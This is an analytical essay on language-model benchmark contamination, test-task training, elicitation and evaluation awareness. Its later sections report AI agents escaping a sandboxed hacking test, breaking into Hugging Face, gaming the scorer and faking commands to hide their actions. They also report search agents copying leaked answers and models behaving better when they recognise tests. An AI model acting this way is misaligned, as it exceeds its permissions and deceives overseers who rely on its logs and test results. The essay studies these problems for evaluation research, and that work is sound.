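If practice explains the newer models' lead, older models given practice should gain a similar lead over those without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older models and compared them with copies they had not fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the lead disappeared.

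They could also make the gap appear by changing only a test's format. MMLU normally lists all the options and asks the model for the letter of the right one. In ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators normally score each option separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did in one version of their biology test.

| Test | Gap with options scored separately | Gap with options listed | Gap with options listed, after fine-tuning |
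|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the gaps below 2 points is statistically significant. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions, but these results provide no evidence that they had more knowledge. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain their advantage, because the older models caught up by training on other questions.

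Differences in test preparation can also make one family of models look better than another. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 clearly beat Meta's Llama 2 at equal compute, while EleutherAI's Pythia models did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, all three families followed much the same trend. Fine-tuning also shrank the apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy at a given amount of compute, to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

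Comparing models at equal training compute does miss one improvement, which is lower running cost. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B and scored about as well, but it costs far less to run because it has roughly a ninth of the parameters.

A longer version of the paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), repeats the comparison on five newer tests. Newer models led on all five, but after fine-tuning the lead disappeared on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Hugging Face had chosen these two for a leaderboard partly because it thought they were unlikely to have leaked. A significant lead remained on the hardest problems in MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question. Cutting MMLU-Pro's questions to four options, like most of the practice questions, reduced the remaining lead from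 2.4 points to 1.6, and it was no longer significant. The fine-tuning data may therefore have been a poor match for MATH and MMLU-Pro, or the newer models may really be somewhat better at them.

A gap that is not statistically significant could still be real. In a related analysis of GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that the newer models had no advantage apart from practice, but the margin of error was about 6 points either way. Their conclusion also assumes that the fine-tuning gave every model as much practice as it could benefit from, and that practice after pretraining has about the same effect as practice during it.

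The longer paper also suggests that some "high quality" web datasets may do well mainly because they contain more text resembling the tests. This could apply to FineWeb-Edu and the winning DataComp-LM dataset, since their builders judged quality largely by benchmark scores.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

An ability is called emergent if small models show no sign of it but it appears suddenly in larger ones. Jason Wei and colleagues reported such abilities in 2022 on several tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. This pattern worries safety researchers because a laboratory could not use small models to forecast when a larger one would acquire a dangerous skill.

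Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each step improves from 70% to 80% to 90%, its score on whole problems goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. They suggested measures that change more smoothly, such as the Brier score, which is based on how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

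On MMLU, however, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp improvement when they used the Brier score. Practice on multiple-choice questions made more difference than the change of metric. They fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of these questions and estimated the threshold each time.

| Practice questions | Compute at which models start to beat guessing | Variation explained by a straight line |
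|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The last column shows how well accuracy follows the logarithm of compute with no threshold. With 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to less than a twentieth of its original value. Only the two smallest models in the study had used less compute than this lower threshold.

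Small models can therefore have more of an ability than an ordinary test shows, and a forecaster who fine-tunes them before testing may see the trend much earlier. The researchers say such forecasts might be preferable for purposes such as safety. But their evidence comes from exam questions and school arithmetic, and a dangerous task that takes many hours may not follow the same pattern.

### The cost of equal preparation

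Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, while testing them took about 400. Fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with pretraining, but it raises the amount needed for an evaluation roughly 25-fold. The evaluator must also have suitable practice data and be able to fine-tune every model, which companies may not allow. If a developer trained on private task data, outsiders may be unable to prepare competitors' models in the same way.

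The choice of practice data also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question teaches the model the format. The model then answers the test questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and training rewards the answers that agree with its own most common answer to each question. To check that the method did not just fit the particular questions, they trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the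 same.

They applied the method to a Qwen mathematics model and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had originally outscored the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead nearly disappeared under the method. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on answers from a much stronger model and stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the original scores came from other teams' papers, and part of the 27 points may be due to differences in how those teams ran the test. The base model clearly caught up with little help, but because the method is also a form of reasoning practice, this does not show that the model could already reason as well as the others.

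### The same problem in different words

Giving models equal amounts of practice data is difficult, partly because a training example can contain the substance of a test question without its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data for Olmo 3 includes a function that does this with different code and variable names.

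The team searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Software converted each text into a vector and found the training items closest to each test question. A language model then judged whether they were duplicates. The team found semantic duplicates for every MBPP question and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. The true Codeforces share is probably higher, because the team searched so little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. The MBPP result is less surprising, because solutions to beginners' exercises are common on the web.

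No published decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. OpenAI's search for 50 matching characters was the most effective. All the methods together removed only 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The Olmo team also missed exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which it reported a score, but it has since corrected this.

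To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half of a test's questions, then tested it on both halves and on a related test. For MuSR, they used two-suspect murder mysteries that software had generated from a tree of clues.

| Fine-tuning data | Half with duplicates | Held-out half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | | 66.0% | 28.3% |
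| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: rewritten mysteries | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP: none | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: rewritten solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The team calls the MuSR result shallow generalisation, meaning that practice helped with new questions from the same test but not with a related test. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles brought almost no improvement, and one way of rewriting them lowered scores.

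Olmo 3 improved on held-out questions, whereas the scores of Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, pretrained on copies of the MATH test, collapsed when the problems were reworded. Different wording in training cannot fully explain this contrast, since exact copies of MuSR questions also helped with the held-out ones. Schaeffer's models were too small to solve such problems by reasoning, so they had little besides memorised text to use. Olmo 3 had 7 billion parameters and already solved 66% of the mysteries. Its fine-tuning data also included step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, from which it could learn a method for solving them.

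The team also tested what it considered a realistic proportion of duplicates. It replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewritten mysteries, four versions of each of 125 originals. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-out mysteries than versions fine-tuned without the duplicates. This probably overstates the effect in practice, because the team based the proportion on MBPP, whose exercises are far more common online, and the searches found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Part of the 11-point difference for Olmo 3 also arose because the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

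The related tests give only weak evidence that the gains were shallow. Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the detective stories paired with MuSR, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. The test paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which are a poor match for logic puzzles. HumanEval was a much better match for MBPP, and the rewritten solutions raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. One of the three models in the realistic experiment also improved slightly on the detective stories.

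Training on rewritten versions of some mysteries gives a model practice for the held-out ones. The gain on the held-out half is therefore another effect of training on the test task, and deleting duplicates of particular questions would not prevent it if similar puzzles remained in the training data.

### Why an average doesn't settle the ranking

Averaging scores across many tasks won't cancel out differences in preparation if one developer prepared more thoroughly for every task, or if the tasks share a format. MMLU's 57 subjects all use multiple-choice questions, so a model trained on that format has an advantage in every subject and therefore in the average.

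Even when models have prepared equally, their ranking by average score can also depend on how each test is scaled. Suppose model A scores 80% on a test with written answers and 50% on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 70% and 58%. A leads on average, by 65 to 64. But guessing earns 50% on the second test. If the organisers rescale that test so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, A gets 0 and B gets 16, so B leads by 43 to 40 from the same answers.

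Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids this, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. If model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, it has the better average rank. Now add two models that do worse than both on those two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, and B's become 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead even though neither model's scores have changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule based on rankings can always avoid such effects and also meet a few other basic conditions of fairness.

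Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied this idea to benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Across 18 benchmarks, they found that the more the tasks disagreed about the models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. Disagreement also makes the result depend heavily on how the organisers combine the tasks. Tasks that all agree give a stable ranking, but the extra ones add little information.

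Preparing models in the same way can remove some of this disagreement. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but Wang and Heckel found that they ranked models quite differently. After the researchers gave every model the same kind of practice, the two rankings were much more alike.

Even when an average is stable, researchers have to justify what they claim it measures. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues against treating any collection of tasks as a measure of general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for odd categories of things and a last door, marked "everything else", that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark is just as limited, because it contains a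 finite set of tasks that particular people chose for particular reasons. Without a theory of what general ability consists of, nobody can say how well even a larger collection represents it. Their objection does not apply to narrower claims, such as that one model solves more school arithmetic problems than another.

### When preparation is progress

Training a model on a useful task can be a good way to improve it. A customer who wants help with Python benefits from a model trained on many Python exercises, even if its skill doesn't extend to unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own work, that shallow generalisation may be enough for most users if developers can include training examples of nearly everything people commonly ask for. The researchers reply that developers should then say openly that they no longer keep training and test tasks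 separate.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare differences in how models prepared for a test to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers likewise want to give every model the same preparation instead of trying to prohibit it.

But some preparation helps only with the test. Few users need a model that is good at the multiple-choice format, whereas better arithmetic is useful in itself. Someone choosing a finished product should also care how it performs as sold, including whatever practice its developer gave it. Fine-tuning every model equally before the test is more useful for comparing base models, which most developers adapt before release anyway, and for judging the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

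## What replaces the fixed public test set

Giving every model the same practice doesn't help when a test's answers have leaked. Test designers have tried marking their questions, hiding them, replacing them and disguising them, but each remedy stops only some leaks. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which remedy fails against each.

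| Type | What reaches the model | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the question itself, in any wording | keeping the question private, or removing it from training data |
| Derivative | the document behind the question | questions that need facts from several sources |
| Temporal | the outcome of an event that the model has to predict | events still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | many questions with the same pattern | altered or newly generated versions |
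| Acquired | the answer, found during the test | cutting off access to it, and checking the logs |

A private test prevents only the first type. A model may still have been trained on the source of a question, such as the Wikipedia articles used for SQuAD. The first four types depend on the training data, but the fifth depends on what a model can access during a run, so a benchmark's designers cannot rule it out in advance.

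### Canary strings

Canary strings are easy to add, but they work only if developers filter for them. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists several leading models that can reproduce the string from BIG-bench, namely GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Their developers evidently did not remove every page containing it. The models did not necessarily train on test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation.

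Google searches its training data for the text of test questions instead of canary strings. The post's author thinks this is weaker, since it can miss pages that discuss a test without quoting it. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini thinks it is stronger, because it catches questions copied without the string. Both points are sound, and a developer could use both methods, but neither method removes the documents that designers took their questions from.

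### Private questions

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a physics test with 71 research-level challenges. The designers published one solution and kept the other 70 private. They also chose answers that are hard to guess, such as arrays of decimal numbers. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions, which do not count towards the score.

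"Private" questions may still reach the companies under test. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, has two hidden sets. Its organisers use the "semi-private" set for commercial models available only over the internet, so the companies' servers receive the puzzles. They use the fully private set for contest entries that run offline. OpenAI paid for the original problems of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics run by Epoch AI. Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and said it would withhold the solutions to about 50 others. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but outsiders cannot check whether it has complied.

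Ordinary testing also exposes questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers revealed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

A trusted third party could run the test instead. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies are often unwilling to hand over a model's parameters, and that the cost of such a service would burden open-source developers most. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) mentions another option, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. In principle, a model could then answer questions without revealing them to its developer, but this is very slow for large models.

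Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that with a private test, outsiders have to rely on the organisation's opinion of its own questions unless it shares them with someone trustworthy.

### New questions and altered ones

LiveBench, a collection of tests for language models, regularly adds new questions. LiveCodeBench takes dated problems from programming contests, so evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench reports that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from September 2023 onwards, as one would expect if it had trained on earlier ones. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically finds facts that have changed since a model's cutoff and writes questions about them.

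Replacing test questions regularly deals with direct and temporal leaks until the new questions enter somebody's training data. It also makes progress harder to track. If one model scores 60% on the spring questions and its successor scores 65% on the autumn ones, the autumn questions may be easier. To check, evaluators can run the old model on the new questions, but only while its developer still offers it.

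*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) is a set of tasks for coding agents. Tencent publishes everything, including the reference solutions, and plans to replace the tasks periodically. It acknowledges that a model may already have seen the original code behind a task, and that new versions will reduce the effect of leaks but not eliminate it.

Software can also generate new questions from existing material. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) does this and checks for memorisation by asking models to reconstruct the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A model can work out a right answer, but it is unlikely to guess the exact wording of a wrong one it hasn't seen. The check works best with short answers, and some lists of options follow a pattern that lets a model predict the next one.

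Distributional contamination is harder to deal with, because a new question may follow a familiar template. Evaluators can change the names or numbers in a known problem, or add an irrelevant sentence. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that models that did well on school arithmetic often failed after such changes. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring anything, then reporting the scores on both versions with margins of error. A large gap between the scores is evidence that a model relies on familiar patterns, but it isn't proof, because an irrelevant sentence may also make a problem harder for someone who understands it.

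A small gap does not prove that a model hasn't seen the test questions, either. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that models have already trained on many of the usual changes, such as shuffled options and reworded questions. In Singh's experiment with private facts, rewording removed almost none of the leak's benefit.

### Tests that adapt to the models

Another approach is to have people search for questions that the best current model gets wrong, train a new model with those questions included, and repeat. Such a benchmark should get harder as models improve. It is expensive because people have to write new questions in every round. Its questions also overrepresent the kinds of problems that the chosen model got wrong.

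*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt that progress can stall on benchmarks that alternate between data collection and training. Performance improves at first but can stop improving after only three rounds, and disagreement among the people labelling the data makes the result worse. Intuitively, a model that has learned to avoid its predecessor's mistakes may make others that the predecessor avoided. Running several rounds separately and then combining their results guarantees more progress but is much more complicated.

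The proof shows only that stalling is possible, and it concerns the use of these benchmarks to improve models. An evaluator who only wants to find failures can still use questions written against a particular model, as long as nobody treats the failure rate on them as typical of ordinary use.

### Questions that a model can use but people cannot read

Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish tests in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from. When a transformer reads a question, it calculates a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. It uses these stored numbers to write its answer, without going back to the text. The researchers propose releasing the numbers and the correct answers but not the questions. Standard training needs the tokens, so they argue that a developer whose crawler collected such a file could not train on it in the usual way.

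The numbers fit only the model that produced them, so they would have to be translated for every other model. Earlier researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance, which is some evidence that translation could work. But the proposal does not include a test of the whole scheme.

Storage is another drawback. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up about 50 gigabytes. If MMLU's 14,042 questions averaged 100 tokens each, the test would need about 700 gigabytes. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a compression method that keeps 12% of the numbers without hurting performance, which would reduce this to 84 gigabytes. Keeping 0.7% would reduce it to about 5 gigabytes, with what they call a subtle effect on performance.

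The main doubt is whether the questions would stay hidden. Researchers have recovered text from such numbers in some models, although the attacks work less well on many newer designs. A model that can answer a question from the stored numbers could perhaps also follow an added instruction to repeat it, which may be an easier attack. Readers also could not check the questions for errors. The format suits single questions much better than conversations or agent tasks, where each step depends on what the model did before.

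### Answers found during the test

None of these ways of protecting training data helps if a model can look up the answer during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent calculated a wrong answer, found the official one and used that instead.

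Agents might do better on these questions simply because the questions are easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the score on the whole test. But blocking Hugging Face doesn't block copies on other sites.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more widely in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six medical tests that students and teachers have copied all over the web. Their main agent, from Alibaba, found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. It got more than 95% of those questions right.

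The agent scored 87.3% on MedMCQA with web search and 72.5% without it. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, finding their answers would explain about 6 of the 15 points gained. The rest could come from legitimate research or from leaks that the detection software missed.

Wang and colleagues also report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The 4% seems to be the difference between a score of 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 whose search results contained no suspicious link. Chance could easily produce such a gap with so few questions, and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149.

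Turning off web access stops a model from looking up a test's answers, but it also makes it impossible to test research skills. Evaluators can instead limit searches to pages from before the test's release, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that search engines' date filters are too unreliable for this. It recommends using stored copies of the web with fixed dates. Stored copies also keep a test's difficulty constant. Chen (2026) points out that difficulty changes on the live web as people add and remove pages.

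The test environment can also contain the answers. A coding task may include the project's version history, where an agent can find the official fix with a few commands. An agent may even get out of its environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face. Angulo and colleagues summarise the investigation by staff of METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and a contractor for Redwood Research.

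Within hours, the agents had worked out from the test itself how to generate the answer to any task, so they had not needed to escape to get the answers. OpenAI says the benchmark's published code was enough to do this. The investigators think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand the scoring program, whereas OpenAI first said the agents were after test solutions. The investigators estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained faked commands, which hid what an agent had really run. Evaluators therefore cannot rely only on an agent's own logs and need to monitor the network from outside.

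### Searching for dangerous abilities

New or private questions do not solve the main difficulty in testing for dangerous abilities. A test of digit recognition estimates average performance on a task that the developer chose in advance. A test of hacking asks whether any user could get the model to do something that nobody specified in training. Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and other help that bring out an ability. If s(f, e) is the success rate of model f with elicitation method e, the evaluator wants to know

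S(f) = max s(f, e), over all the methods a user might try

but can measure this maximum only over the methods that the evaluators themselves tried. Chance and leaks aside, the measured value can be too low but not too high.

The number of attempts can greatly affect a test's result. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Even 50 failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of nearly 6%. An attacker may need only one success at a task such as finding a flaw in a program.

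A model's score can also depend on how much the evaluator spends. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on ARC-AGI. An evaluator with a smaller budget might have reported a much lower score for the same model. Angulo and colleagues advise evaluators to say when performance was still rising at the largest budget they tried, so that readers treat the result as a minimum. Fine-tuning a model before the test can also reveal ability that prompting does not, as it did with multiple-choice questions.

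Developers do not always search thoroughly. According to Angulo and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its safety evaluations did not let the model reason step by step or choose the best of several attempts. They also had two people examine 38 documents, including developers' reports on their models, benchmark papers and reports by outside evaluators. Most mentioned something about how the test was run, but only 13% gave enough detail about the elicitation. None of the 12 developer reports did, and no document addressed all five types of contamination. The two readers often disagreed on how to score a document, so the percentages are rough.

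### How leaks affect safety tests

A leak can distort safety tests in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous ability looks more dangerous than it is, like the Claude model that "solved" broken hacking exercises. A model may also look safer than it is if it has learned the approved responses to a published test of refusal or honesty but doesn't behave that way elsewhere. These studies have not measured this second effect, but it is a plausible inference from how memorisation works.

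Leaks do not always visibly affect scores on ability tests. *AICrypto* (2025) compared models' results on 85 hacking challenges that have official solutions online and 65 that do not. Models did no better on the challenges with published solutions and tended to do slightly worse. The solutions therefore probably did not raise scores much, though those challenges may have been harder, which would hide a small benefit.

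Training on examples of good behaviour can also produce a real improvement, as it may have done for the models that Tice and colleagues trained on stories of aligned AI. The concern is greatest when a model has learned only the wording of a test. New questions can help check for that, but they cannot show how a model behaves outside the test's format.

Overestimating a hazard may delay a harmless model or lead to unnecessary restrictions, but further tests can correct the mistake. Underestimating the hazard may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, which someone may misuse before anyone tests it again.

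### Safety scores and general ability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Eriksson and colleagues cite work by Richard Ren and colleagues (2024), who combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single number and checked how closely its safety scores followed that number. Scores on many safety tests, including those for truthfulness and moral knowledge, followed it closely, though scores on others, such as some tests of bias, did not. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for the danger that a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

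Researchers can separate safety from general ability the way effective robustness was measured for CLIP, by fitting a line that predicts models' safety scores from their general ability. If the line predicts 70% for a new model and the model scores 72%, only the extra 2 points need an explanation other than general ability.

A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model that gives fewer false medical answers is safer for patients, even if it does so because it knows more medicine. But scores on such a test give little evidence of whether safety research achieved anything beyond what a larger model would have brought. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include, and it could change as developers train more directly for safety.

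### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, and equally often in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 60% of tests, an evaluator would see misbehaviour in only 4% of them. Keeping the questions private would not help if the model recognises tests by their style.

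In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Anthropic reported the same year that, in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. The 13% counts only suspicions the model stated without being asked, so it can't be compared directly with the 83%, which measures how well a model can spot tests when asked.

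Neither figure measures how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the model's behaviour in similar situations that differ mainly in how much they resemble a test, or suppress its internal signs of recognising a test and see whether it behaves worse.

Models may learn to recognise tests in at least two ways. One is from descriptions of tests in their training data. Models that can reproduce BIG-bench's canary string have evidently trained on some pages related to evaluation. They could have learned what tests look like from those pages, but this doesn't show that the pages are the reason they can recognise one.

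The other explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model may earn more reward by working out how a program will score it. The July 2026 incident provides some direct evidence for this. Angulo and colleagues report that OpenAI found earlier training had rewarded its agents for searching their environment for hidden files and evaluation code. During the hacking test, the agents already had a way to produce the answers but kept going because they believed the scorer also checked how they had obtained them. The investigators say the scorer did not check this. The incident shows that training can teach a model to look for the scorer, but not how much training contributes to recognising tests in general.

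People's success in the Needham study suggests a simpler cause, which is that many tests look artificial. A model could notice that a supposed company has only three employees and one tempting secret file without having read about the benchmark or been rewarded for finding its scorer. More realistic tests would help with this. To separate the other two causes, researchers could train matched models with and without text about AI evaluation, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI in general, and test each model before and after the same reinforcement learning.
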